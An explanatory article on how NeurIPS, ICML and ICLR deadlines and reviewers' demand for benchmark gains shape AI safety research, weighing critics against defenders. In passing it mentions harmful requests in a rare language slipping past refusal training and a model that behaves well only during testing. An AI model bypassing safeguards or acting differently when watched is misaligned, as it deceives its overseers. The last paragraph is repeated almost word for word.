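# Machine learning conference deadlines, reviewer demands for benchmark gains, and AI safety research

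## Submission deadlines, review and decisions at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, while researchers in most other sciences rely on journals. The three leading general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each takes submissions for its main programme once a year, sends them to volunteer reviewers and accepts roughly a quarter.

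AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, submit many of their papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Some critics argue that conference deadlines and reviewers who look for measured improvements push safety research toward problems that produce quantitative results in time to submit. Other researchers defend the system, want to reform it, or would rather publish some safety work elsewhere.

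The dispute is heated because acceptance affects careers. Doctoral programmes, hiring committees and industrial labs treat papers at these conferences as evidence of ability, much as biologists treat articles in leading journals, and grant reviewers also consider these papers. Researchers whose work does not fit the conferences therefore have a harder time getting a job or research funding.

### Two intervals of about four months

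The most recent full-paper deadlines were 6 May 2026 for NeurIPS and 25 September 2026 for ICLR. The next is 22 January 2027 for ICML, which its program chairs confirm in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, a post by Huang, Mairal and colleagues.

| Conference | Abstract due | Full paper due | Decision | Review turnaround | Gap to next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 Sept 2026 | 141 days | 142 days (ICLR) |
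| ICLR 2027 | 18 Sept 2026 | 25 Sept 2026 | 16 Dec 2026 | 82 days | 119 days (ICML) |
| ICML 2027 | 14 Jan 2027 | 22 Jan 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 101 days | 104 days (NeurIPS, if again due on 6 May) |

The ICLR dates in the table come from the call for papers, which matches the ICLR home page. ICLR's author guidelines list a different schedule, with papers due on 16 September and decisions on 9 December.

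In the field, a "four-month cycle" can mean either the deadline gap or the review turnaround, shown in the last two columns of the table. The deadline gap is the time from one major conference's submission deadline to the next one's. With three deadlines a year, it averages about 122 days, but it ranges from a little over three months between ICML and NeurIPS to more than four and a half between NeurIPS and ICLR. The review turnaround is the time from submitting a paper to receiving the decision. It averages 108 days across the three conferences in the table and varies from year to year. In the previous cycle, ICLR took 120 days, from submission on 24 September 2025 to decisions on 22 January 2026. Its organisers have cut that by more than five weeks for 2027.

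If the calendar changes what people choose to study, as critics claim, it does so mainly through the gap between deadlines, which sets how often they can try to publish. The turnaround sets how long a team waits before it knows whether to move on or try again. Neither interval determines how long a research project lasts, since a team can work through several deadlines without submitting anything. ICLR's organisers encourage this in the 2027 call. They tell newcomers who are unsure of their work to wait a year, and tell veterans that they most want "your slow science".

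### What a submission contains

Suppose a team has a new way of training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. To show that it works, the team needs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. The benchmark might be several hundred harmful requests, scored by the share the chatbot fulfils. The team also needs a baseline, an existing method to compare the new one with, such as the refusal training already in common use. If the chatbot fulfils fewer of the requests than any published system, the team can report a new state of the art (SOTA), the best published score on a benchmark at a given time.

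Other safety papers are conceptual or report negative results. The main contribution of a conceptual paper is a definition, framework, argument or problem statement. For example, it might define what it means for a model to behave well only during testing, and argue about which kinds of training could produce such a model. A negative result is a finding that a method, claim or expectation fails, and the term covers both refutations and impossibility proofs. For example, a second team might find that translating requests into a rare language gets past the new refusal training.

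### From abstract to decision

The refusal-training paper goes to NeurIPS 2026. The team must register an abstract and the names of all the authors by 4 May. After that date, nobody can join or leave the author list, according to the NeurIPS handbook (2026). Under the same handbook, authors also choose a contribution type, and negative results are one of the options. The full paper is due on 6 May, with at most nine pages of main text and no author names. Review is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. If the paper breaks the rules on length or anonymity, the organisers can reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Deadlines are also strict, and ICML's policy states that "In no circumstances will extensions be given."

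Next the organisers match the paper with reviewers. Many reviewers are authors themselves, and at ICLR anyone with three or more submissions has to review at least six papers. The NeurIPS team sees its reviews on 22 July, eleven weeks after the deadline, but the reviewers have the paper for only part of that time. ICML's more detailed timetable for 2026 allowed two weeks for assigning papers, then four weeks for reviewers to read their whole batch and write their reviews. Each reviewer gives a written assessment and a numerical score. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), Xu, Dai and colleagues found that equal scores do not mean equal chances of acceptance in different research areas.

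Authors can reply from 27 July to 3 August. They have twelve days to deal with objections, counting from the release of the reviews to the start of the discussion. If a reviewer wants a comparison with one more baseline, the team has to run that experiment in that time or argue that it is unnecessary. ICLR allows two weeks for the same exchange, and lets authors revise the paper and add a tenth page for new results.

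From 3 to 10 August, the reviewers confer without the authors. This stage is led by the area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML expects its area chairs to know several sub-areas of machine learning well enough to judge how much a submission adds to earlier work. Senior area chairs rank above them, followed by the program chairs, who are responsible for the final list.

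An area chair can override the scores. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often sided with them. The program chairs also rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair documented a serious fault that the reviewers had missed. So a paper without a striking benchmark score can still be accepted over its reviewers' objections if the area chair sees its value and has time to argue for it.

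The NeurIPS decision arrives on 24 September.

### After a rejection

A paper that NeurIPS rejects can go to ICLR next, but ICLR's abstract deadline falls six days before the NeurIPS decision and its full-paper deadline one day after. ICLR's organisers delete placeholder abstracts and forbid authors to submit a paper that is under review elsewhere. A team that wants to keep ICLR open must therefore register a genuine abstract while NeurIPS is still considering the same work, and risk the organisers counting it as a parallel submission. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the team can remove the ICLR entry by withdrawing before the full-paper deadline. If NeurIPS rejects it, a team that didn't register an abstract must wait for ICML's deadline on 22 January, 120 days after the NeurIPS decision.

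If the team did register, it has a day to revise the paper. It gets new reviews on 5 November, can discuss them with the reviewers until 18 November and hears the decision on 16 December. If the paper is rejected again, the team has 37 days until the ICML deadline. ICML announces decisions on 3 May 2027, 362 days after the paper was first submitted and after three rounds of review. ICLR also keeps rejected papers publicly online with their reviews and the authors' names.

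Five weeks between a decision and the next deadline is long by recent standards. In 2026, ICLR released its decisions six days before the ICML deadline of 28 January, and ICML released its own on 30 April, six days before the NeurIPS deadline. In six days a rejected team can fix the wording and perhaps add a small experiment, but not rethink the paper, so it either resubmits nearly the same text or skips the next conference.

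### How many papers pass through

All three conferences have grown fast. The figures here cover all of machine learning, of which safety is a small part. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and it accepted 5,290 (24.5%) of the 2025 submissions. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 main-track submissions and 6,552 acceptances, about 27%.

ICLR has grown the most. Xu and colleagues count 2,978 effective submissions in 2021 and 18,790 in 2026, a 6.3-fold rise in five years. Their count covers accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers that at least three reviewers had assessed, and excludes withdrawals that amount to desk rejections. ICLR (2026) reports a slightly higher total of 19,525 valid submissions in its retrospective on the review process. Authors withdrew 5,042 of these, and 13,763 received an accept-or-reject decision. The conference accepted 5,357 papers, according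 to the fact sheet of ICLR (2026), which is 27% of all submissions and 39% of those that received a decision.

This growth has brought in many new area chairs. ICLR went from 823 area chairs in 2025 to 1,634 in 2026, so at least 811 of them had not held the role there the year before. The NeurIPS chairs also recruited more first-time area chairs in 2025, and warned that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. Individual workloads are heavy too. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2026) describes receiving 16 papers as an area chair, more than at any earlier conference, and having to find time for them during the working day and on weekends.

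ICLR has responded by limiting submissions. For 2027, no author may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors may submit only one if neither they nor their co-authors have published at a recognised machine learning venue. ICLR explains that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and that such papers, when they reached full review, succeeded about half as often as the rest. The one-paper limit matters to safety research because some people in the field come from philosophy, policy or independent study, and may have neither a publication at such a venue nor a co-author with one.

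### The share that concerns safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety and AI ethics treat racial harm, has the broadest recent count of safety papers. It covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR account for 59% of them, and the rest come from another general AI conference, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was 1.5%. Leaving out the three ethics conferences does not change the 2025 figure.

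The share depends on how AI safety is defined. Silva counts work that tries to align, interpret or secure very capable models out of concern that they will pursue the wrong goals, serve people who mean harm, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Work on the reliability of narrower systems goes into a separate class, and most work on social bias goes under ethics. A language model sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts. A second model repeated the first step, which separated possible safety and ethics papers from the rest, and its classifications matched the first model's for 98% of papers. For the papers that remained, the two models' classifications matched 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim. Errors of that size can't explain the steep rise, but the 6.4% is best read as an estimate under a narrow definition.

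The 2,182 safety papers are concentrated in a few areas. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 35%. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, makes up 19%, and training methods for alignment another 18%. Agent foundations and alignment theory, the category closest to conceptual work, has 37 papers, or 1.7%. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk total only 28 papers, though they include some of the dangers that people outside the field hear most about.

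Silva also found that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. This fits the critics' picture of a field organised around numbers but doesn't prove it. A paper can use an automated metric to measure how well an explanation matches a model's inner workings without trying to beat a benchmark record. The count also includes only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected other kinds of work, authors never wrote it, or they published it elsewhere.

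## The view that deadlines and reviewers push safety research toward benchmark gains

Few of the safety papers that the main conferences accept are conceptual, and critics blame deadlines and reviewing. They argue that researchers get more papers accepted if they choose projects they can finish before the next deadline and produce results that a busy reviewer can read off a table. On this view, someone who wants a career in safety soon learns to pick a benchmark and beat it. Most of the people who developed this argument were writing about machine learning in general, and only a few recent authors have applied it to safety.

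### Too little time to check and think

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has since turned to AI safety, made one of the best-known complaints about deadlines in 2020, when he was on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board. His *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* reproduces a message he sent to the NeurIPS board that year. In the rush before a deadline, he wrote, "there is not enough time to check things properly". His group also submitted to vision and language conferences, so it faced a deadline roughly every two months. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline and asked for an idea they could finish in time. Bengio felt convinced from long experience that some of the most important advances had come from slower work, but he did not compare rushed papers with slow ones.

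Lee (2018), in *Submit to journals*, had already explained how a deadline could change the subject of research as well as its quality. Submitting to conferences by default, she argued, "incentivizes work that can be completed in three months". In her view, letting teams with unfinished projects wait for the next deadline does not solve this. A project planned for six months differs from a three-month project that overruns, because people choose their question with the time limit in mind, and with three months most will extend something that already exists. She listed new metrics, theory, surveys of a subfield, debates about what researchers ought to do, and definitions as the work that loses out. Her example of a missing definition was what it means for a model to be interpretable. Interpretability has since become the largest area of published safety research, by Silva's count.

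Lee's "three months" was a rounded figure. The ICLR and ICML deadlines were 105 days apart, and the ICML and NeurIPS deadlines 98, according to the dates she gave for 2017 and 2018. Both gaps are a little longer now. She also considered whether researchers in such a competitive field would publish even sooner without deadlines. She thought it unlikely, since her colleagues were already working past midnight and running short of computing power.

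### Reviewers who ask for a solution

The other half of the criticism is about what reviewers reward. Jeff Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, writes papers showing that particular neural networks fail at things earlier authors said they could do. In a blog post about his rejections, Bowers reports that reviewers seldom dispute the failures but object that he hasn't fixed them. One ICML reviewer kept a negative recommendation after reading his team's reply because the paper still offered no way to overcome the problem it described. An ICLR reviewer wrote that the paper would have been stronger with "mechanisms or solutions".

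Bowers thinks such reviewers misunderstand falsification. If a published paper claims that a model can do something, showing that it can't is enough to refute the claim. The critic shouldn't also have to build a better model or show that every possible future model would fail too. He accepts that a refutation deserves publication only if it undermines an important claim, but there are many important claims in safety research. If a researcher shows that a popular kind of refusal training breaks down, developers need to know that before relying on it, even if nobody has a replacement.

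Bowers's evidence is a selection of reviews of his own papers, and one is milder than his summary suggests. The ICML editor wrote that a remedy was "not necessary for acceptance" and asked for a more thorough investigation. Bowers got the same kind of response from *PLOS Computational Biology*, a journal without yearly deadlines. So if he is right about reviewers, their preference for solutions has some source other than conference deadlines.

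Others report similar experiences. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the complaint into a proposal in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). In *an alignment journal coming soon*, the founders of a new journal for alignment research say they think work that doesn't advance an accepted benchmark has poor odds at conferences.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that reviewers short of time give too much weight to whatever they can check easily, such as benchmark scores. The paper's twelve authors include Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Adding reviewers doesn't help much, because errors cancel out only when people make different ones. Reviewers who all take the same shortcut will undervalue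 the same kind of paper.

### How the criticism developed

In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe had the opposite worry, that AI researchers described their systems but rarely published evaluations of how well they worked. Benchmarks helped address this. By 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues had found that search engine researchers kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, so the many improvements they reported added up to very little progress.

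Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) cite both episodes in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, written for a debate at ICML, and add a more recent case from language modelling. Researchers had credited a series of better scores to new network designs. The scores were real, but another team found that the gains came from more careful tuning of the training settings. When tuned with the same care, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 topped the leaderboard.

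Lipton and Steinhardt also suggested why reviewers accept such papers. A conference gives each paper a single round of review. If a reviewer rejects a flawed paper with excellent numbers, the authors may send it unchanged to the next conference, where reviewers may miss the flaw. Reviewers may therefore feel they have "no choice but to accept papers with strong quantitative findings". Experienced reviewers with too many papers may also fall back on a mental checklist, which favors formulaic papers over ambitious ones. Lipton and Steinhardt presented all this as speculation. They also blamed reviewers' fondness for novelty and equations, so their paper only partly supports the claim that reviewers care mainly about scores.

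By the early 2020s critics, especially in language processing, were using the term "SOTA-chasing" for the habit of choosing and judging research mainly by whether it beats the best published score. Lipton and Steinhardt had mostly been concerned with how people wrote up their research, but later critics also worried about which research people chose to do. In 2026 Lotfi and colleagues raised that concern about safety research in a paper published by ICML.

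### An invented example of choosing a project

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two pressures combine. A doctoral student can choose between two projects. Project A tests a new kind of refusal training on an existing benchmark. It takes four months and has a 30% chance of acceptance at each submission. Project B would define what it means for a model to behave well only during testing. It takes twelve months and has a 15% chance.

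| | Project A | Project B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of work | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Chance of acceptance, one submission | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Expected acceptances per month of work | 0.075 | 0.0125 | 6 |
| Chance of acceptance within three submissions | 65.7% | 38.6% | 1.7 |
| The same, per month of work | 0.164 | 0.032 | 5.1 |

With one submission each, a month spent on project A yields six times as many expected acceptances as a month spent on B. The difference in time accounts for a factor of three, and reviewers' preference for A accounts for a factor of two. The time difference is harder to overcome. If reviewers liked both projects equally, A would still yield three times as many expected acceptances per month, and B would need a 90% chance of acceptance to match it.

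Rejected authors usually try again, though. Bengio complained that they draw a new sample of reviewers at the next conference, and that with enough noise in the process most papers get in somewhere. If *p* is the chance of acceptance at each attempt, the chance of at least one acceptance in three attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. That is 65.7% for A (1 − 0.7³) and 38.6% for B (1 − 0.85³), so A is 1.7 times as likely as B to be accepted, down from twice as likely with a single attempt. B still takes eight more months of work, so A still comes out about five times ahead per month.

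The formula overstates the chance of eventual acceptance because it treats each committee's decision as independent. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had two committees judge the same set of papers. Each committee accepted about one in six of the papers the other had rejected, compared with one in four of all submissions, according to *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*. If the chances in the example also fell by a third after a first rejection, the chance of acceptance within three attempts would be 55% for A and 31% for B, a ratio of about 1.8. Authors who improve their paper between attempts will do better than these figures suggest.

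The conference calendar has little to do with the factor of three, since Project B takes a year whether a venue has three deadlines annually or accepts papers every day. Deadlines do delay projects that just miss one. Suppose they fell exactly four months apart. A team that began a five-month project right after one deadline would have to wait until month eight to submit, while a team that trimmed the work to four months could submit two papers in that time. A thirteen-month project would also wait three months, until month sixteen, but that delay is much smaller relative to the project's length. Deadlines thus give people a reason to cut a project down to fit between them, as Lee argued. The larger disadvantage of slow work comes from employers and funders who count papers, and it would remain under rolling review.

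Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, model this sort of reasoning as a game in which reviewers also make choices. Authors choose between exploratory work and acceptance-oriented work, which they plan around what reviewers are likely to reward. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or rely on superficial signs of merit. An author's payoff is *Bp* − *c*, where *B* is the value of an acceptance, *p* the chance of getting one and *c* the cost of the work. Acceptance-oriented work has an advantage of α + β*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, α is the advantage when all reviews are careful, and β is how much the advantage grows if all reviews become superficial.

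Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an acceptance is worth 10 units and that acceptance-oriented work takes half a unit less effort than exploratory work. Careful reviewers accept it 10 percentage points less often, which loses the author one unit on average, so α is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Superficial reviewers accept it 20 points more often, a difference of 30 points from careful reviewers, so β is 3. Acceptance-oriented work is then better for the author on average once *y* exceeds 0.5/3, or about 17%, so one superficial reviewer in five would be enough even if all the careful ones prefer the exploratory paper.

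In the model, this problem can reinforce itself. If authors produce more papers because work aimed at acceptance takes little effort, reviewers have more to read and more of them review carelessly, which makes such work even more rewarding. Under some conditions, a field can settle into either of two stable states, one with exploration and careful review and one with neither. The second state can persist even if nobody wants it, because anyone who changes course alone ends up worse off. Liu and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that write and review papers, and they use illustrative numbers, so their model shows that a field could get stuck this way but doesn't show that any conference has.

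### How a score replaces the question

Deadlines and reviewers can push safety research toward benchmark gains even when researchers act in good faith. A researcher might want to know whether the public can trust a certain chatbot. No test can answer that, so she measures how often the chatbot fulfils a fixed list of harmful requests. This is a sensible start, and she explains in her paper's limitations section what the measure leaves out. But she has only four months, and she uses the score from each experiment to decide which version of the training to keep. Reviewers ask how it compares with two more baselines. A year later, another team cites her paper as an advance in safety and uses the same list, because a new one would make the results hard to compare. By then, people who set out to learn whether the chatbot is trustworthy spend their days checking whether its score rises, and no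 one can say when the goal changed. Even with a better score, the chatbot may still fulfil harmful requests made in a rare language.

Lipton and Steinhardt described an earlier case of this problem in machine learning. They noted that "reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge of AI but had come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. They warned that a field can hide a lack of progress by giving the name of an unsolved task to an easier one.

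Lotfi and colleagues argue that safety is especially vulnerable to this pressure. Whether a system is safe or aligned, unlike whether a photograph shows a bird, depends on standards that people have to work out among themselves and haven't yet agreed on. Decades of use also gave researchers reason to believe that better scores on capability benchmarks went with real progress. Safety benchmarks have no such record, so "we are optimizing proxies before validating that they track the underlying goals". They worry that the field will settle on whichever measure catches on first and stop looking for a better one. They also point out that safety papers won awards at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024 and at ICLR in 2025, and they don't claim that the conferences ignore safety.

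In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) offers a more personal explanation. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice tries to work out how to get a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors it learns from. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob picks an easier problem, has results to show and gets more funding. If this happens many times, most of the people left will be working on easier problems and will sincerely feel that they are making progress.

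Wentworth adds a third character, Carol, who glimpses the hard part of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something manageable. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version is a useful step or that it will help with today's models. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether the work is useful, because everyone around her treats it as useful.

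Wentworth admits that he is guessing at what other people think, and he assumes that most safety researchers are working on the wrong problems. His story also doesn't involve a conference, since Bob's rewards come from short grants and training programmes. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment, because he thinks few newcomers have the technical background to make progress on the hard problems. If he is right, much of the substitution would continue without conference deadlines, because any funder who wants visible results within a few months can cause it.

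### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that authors respond to their odds of acceptance and care most about those odds. The hypothetical student cares about the number of papers, but a student who thinks one influential paper is worth more than six minor ones should choose project B. An example from Lotfi and colleagues supports both sides. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce images by setting two networks against each other, did not claim to outperform existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. NIPS accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Few students can count on such success, and those who need a job within two years may not be able to wait to find out whether a paper becomes influential.

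The case also assumes that conceptual work takes longer and is accepted less often. People who do such work tend to agree. *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), an analysis of AI for medical imaging, describes conceptual work as slower to mature and riskier for early-career researchers, for whom benchmark gains are a clearer path to reward. It presents this as a common pattern with exceptions, and medical imaging is a fairly different field from AI safety. Some conceptual papers are also quick to write because they need no experiments. If project B took four months, A's advantage on a single submission would shrink from six to two, and it would disappear if reviewers also treated the two projects alike.

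The harm is harder to establish, since no one can point to the papers that researchers never wrote. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but a critic could use it against almost any way of judging research. Researchers can at least check whether the two pressures exist by looking at records of reviewers' scores and submission times.

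## The view that benchmarks and conference review keep safety research rigorous

People who defend the conferences worry less that good papers will go unwritten than that nobody will catch the errors in bad ones. A researcher, her colleagues and her funders may all sincerely believe that her new refusal training works. If they are wrong, someone with no stake in the method needs a way to find out, and defenders think benchmarks and outside reviewers provide one.

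Defenders of this view support three practices that are easy to confuse: peer review, measurement on benchmarks, and the requirement that a paper beat an earlier score. Critics object mainly to the last, so someone can agree with them and still think highly of peer review and benchmarks.

### Checking a claim without trusting its author

According to Narayanan's course notes, *Pre-read* (2024), the practice of using shared benchmarks originated decades ago in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in response to a credibility crisis in language technology. Narayanan calls the practice a key to machine learning's rapid progress. He also co-wrote, with eleven others, the 2026 paper that warns against benchmark-driven AI, so it is evidently possible to hold both views.

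Suppose the refusal-training team reports that its chatbot fulfils 4% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, against 10% for the baseline. A sceptic with access to both models can run them on the same requests and check the result. She doesn't have to know the team, share its views on alignment or follow the reasoning behind the method. If the team had only argued that its training should work, she would need to understand the argument well enough to find any flaws, and the few people who could do that might be the team's own collaborators.

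Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". In theory, a public test should soon become unreliable. If thousands of teams keep adjusting their models to score well on the same questions, they will pick models that happen to suit those questions and do worse on new ones. Statisticians therefore recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Hardt's remark comes from a summary for the institute that has the same title as his book on the subject, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In the book, he concedes nearly everything critics say about narrow goals, gaming and poor transfer to the real world.

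In Hardt's account, the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another, but their scores do not. Much of his evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs central to advances in image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

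*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photographs. On one version of the new test, the thirteen models that had ranked highest on the old one each lost between 0.5 and 1 percentage points in accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Competitions show a similar pattern. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard, while the organisers withhold other data for the final ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites research showing that the public order predicted the final one remarkably well, and describes this result as surprising.

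Even for images, progress on a benchmark carries over to practical tasks only to a limited extent. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) compared models on practical tasks such as spotting disease in cassava leaves. On four of the datasets, a model's rank correlated significantly better with its average result on the other practical tasks than with its ImageNet score. The researchers still suspect that most methods that help on ImageNet are useful for some real tasks.

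This is good evidence that benchmarks can rank methods, but it concerns machine learning in general, and mostly image recognition. It is also less useful to someone deciding whether to release a chatbot, because the safer of two chatbots may still be too dangerous to release. That decision depends on how often the chatbot will fulfil harmful requests in use. This rate is a score, and Hardt says scores do not carry over from one dataset to another.

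Hardt names three further problems with benchmarks for language models, and each of them affects safety:

- Nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training, so a worse model may win because it had more practice on similar questions. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before the test. For refusal this would defeat the purpose, since extra training on refusals changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.
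- Many benchmarks combine results from different tasks into a single ranking. This works like an election with several voters, and it has similar paradoxes. Adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.
- As models overtake the people who assess them, researchers turn to other models as judges, and these favour their own answers. Statistical corrections help only a little when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. At best they are worth a doubling of the number of human judgements.

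Researchers at Hardt's institute have proved that progress on benchmarks that get harder as models improve can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. This matters for safety research, where such benchmarks might seem a good fit because attackers also adapt.

### Reputation on the forums

Defenders also ask what would replace the conferences' standards. Much conceptual safety research appears on online forums, mainly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which have no appointed reviewers. In 2022 an academic who works on AI safety argued that, without established standards of rigour, the forums resemble a badly functioning social science, in which fashion, personality and celebrity too strongly influence which research people value. The academic acknowledged knowing this about social science only by hearsay.

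A commenter then described what such a field would reward. With the field growing quickly, people could gain status by publishing fast and claiming large contributions. Without rigour and metrics, they would do best by announcing and naming new research directions, using impressive mathematics that supports no useful claim, or offering intricate philosophy with no experiments. They would also want the approval of insiders. The commenter thought this might be limited by the fact that most people on the forums believe safety is the most important research problem and wouldn't knowingly draw attention away from better work to help their careers.

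Both contributors were describing a community they knew, and neither gave figures. The conferences have some of the same faults. Lockwood (2021) complains in *In Defense of the Paper* about mathematics that authors include because reviewers expect it. His example is a famous paper on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. The paper spends nearly a page proving that a simple version of its method converges on a solution, but the proofs don't apply to the version it recommends, which uses neural networks.

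Double-blind review helps conferences limit the influence of a researcher's fame, whereas forum readers usually know whether a post comes from someone prominent. But this is an argument for peer review rather than for benchmarks, and it would apply equally to a philosophy journal that uses none.

Reviewers may not supply much of this rigour. In *We Are Over-Indexing on Paper Acceptance*, written in 2021 but not published until 2026, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel describes his latest reviews as mostly "cursory and incorrect". He was not a neutral judge, since he had just had papers rejected, but the disagreement between the two NIPS committees in 2014 also suggests that a single decision is weak evidence of quality. Peer review may do more good before submission, by making authors look up earlier work and explain their own to a stranger.

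When other forum members asked what rigour meant, the academic said it meant either formal definitions and proofs or experiments that researchers describe, carry out and interpret well. Examples would include a precise definition of what it means for a model to behave well only during testing, or a careful demonstration that refusal training fails in a rare language. Another defender of rigour thought that people too readily call their work unpublishable when they need to explain it better, but agreed with the critics that machine learning overrates new algorithms. This person thought the field undervalues careful evaluation and the study of how existing systems fail, and is too dismissive of speculative and conceptual research.

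Some forum members objected that demanding rigour discourages ideas before anyone can make them precise, and that this loss is harder to see than the progress a rigorous field makes. One suggestion was to let people sketch a new idea loosely, and to insist on definitions or experiments once there is a large literature whose authors keep misunderstanding each other. Conference reviewers could adopt that rule without demanding higher benchmark scores.

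### Readers outside the safety community

Many people who could help with safety research don't follow the forums. One academic in the field described urging safety researchers outside universities to write proper papers for machine learning venues. They answered that this was a lot of work, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When the academic reminded them of experts they had never met, they said they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or the motivation. The academic concluded that funders should only support work that outsiders can follow. In a more cynical moment, the academic added that not publishing also protects researchers from competitors with more skill and experience.

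Another participant in the discussion had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found so little connection to code or mathematics in the articles that they couldn't even call the argument wrong.

The most serious objection was about time. One researcher thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the useful work they did, or reduce it further if it influenced what they chose to study. This researcher had reached many neuroscientists through posts and direct contact, without a peer-reviewed paper in their field. Academics already working on safety could also pass on good ideas from the forums. Another participant doubted the cynical explanation, since anyone with a link can read a forum post for free.

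A supporter of publishing replied that most of the benefit of a paper goes to other people, so researchers who weigh only the burden on themselves will publish too little. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle how large the burden is. In a separate discussion, one participant estimated that turning a rough preprint into a peer-reviewed paper takes 10–20% of a project's time. The participant thought most of this work made the paper clearer and the results sounder, and that pure waste, such as reformatting or running an experiment with a foregone conclusion, came to 5% at most. An interpretability researcher with a paper at ICLR thought the burden was larger. For this researcher, it came mainly from reshaping the results and the story around them to please reviewers, and it became extreme if it affected the choice of project.

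The critics' complaint is about that last drawback. Wanting a wider audience gives researchers a reason to write clearly, cite earlier work and face outside reviewers, but it may also add to the pressure toward benchmark gains. A well-written preprint can provide some of the same benefit without a conference.

### Requiring an improvement

Defenders' best answer to critics of the expectation that a paper beat earlier work is that a method can sound convincing and make no difference. Many people can think of a training method that ought to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. If reviewers ask each new method to outperform an existing one on the same requests, they can set aside those that add nothing without deciding whose reasoning is more persuasive. This also gives each team a reason to start from the best method so far, which helps improvements accumulate.

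Machine learning's history gives this argument some support. Hardt considers competition on leaderboards the main way the field has advanced. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts his term "iron rule" for the norm that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by outperforming the state of the art. It also credits benchmark-driven research with a first Nobel Prize, which John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in 2024 for predicting protein structures. Biologists can check a predicted structure against one determined in the laboratory, but safety researchers seldom have such an independent check. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that people who equate rigour with benchmark results may not ask whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

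The ImageNet evidence also shows that a test like this can separate a strong method from a weak one, but not always the record-holder from the runner-up. On the new photographs, the model in first place on the old test came second, and nine of the top thirteen changed places with a neighbour. The two leaders had tied at 96.2% on the old test, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so a small difference was enough to reverse their order.

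The top two methods had tied at 96.2% on the old test, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. A test like this can separate a strong method from a weak one, but not always the best method from the second best.

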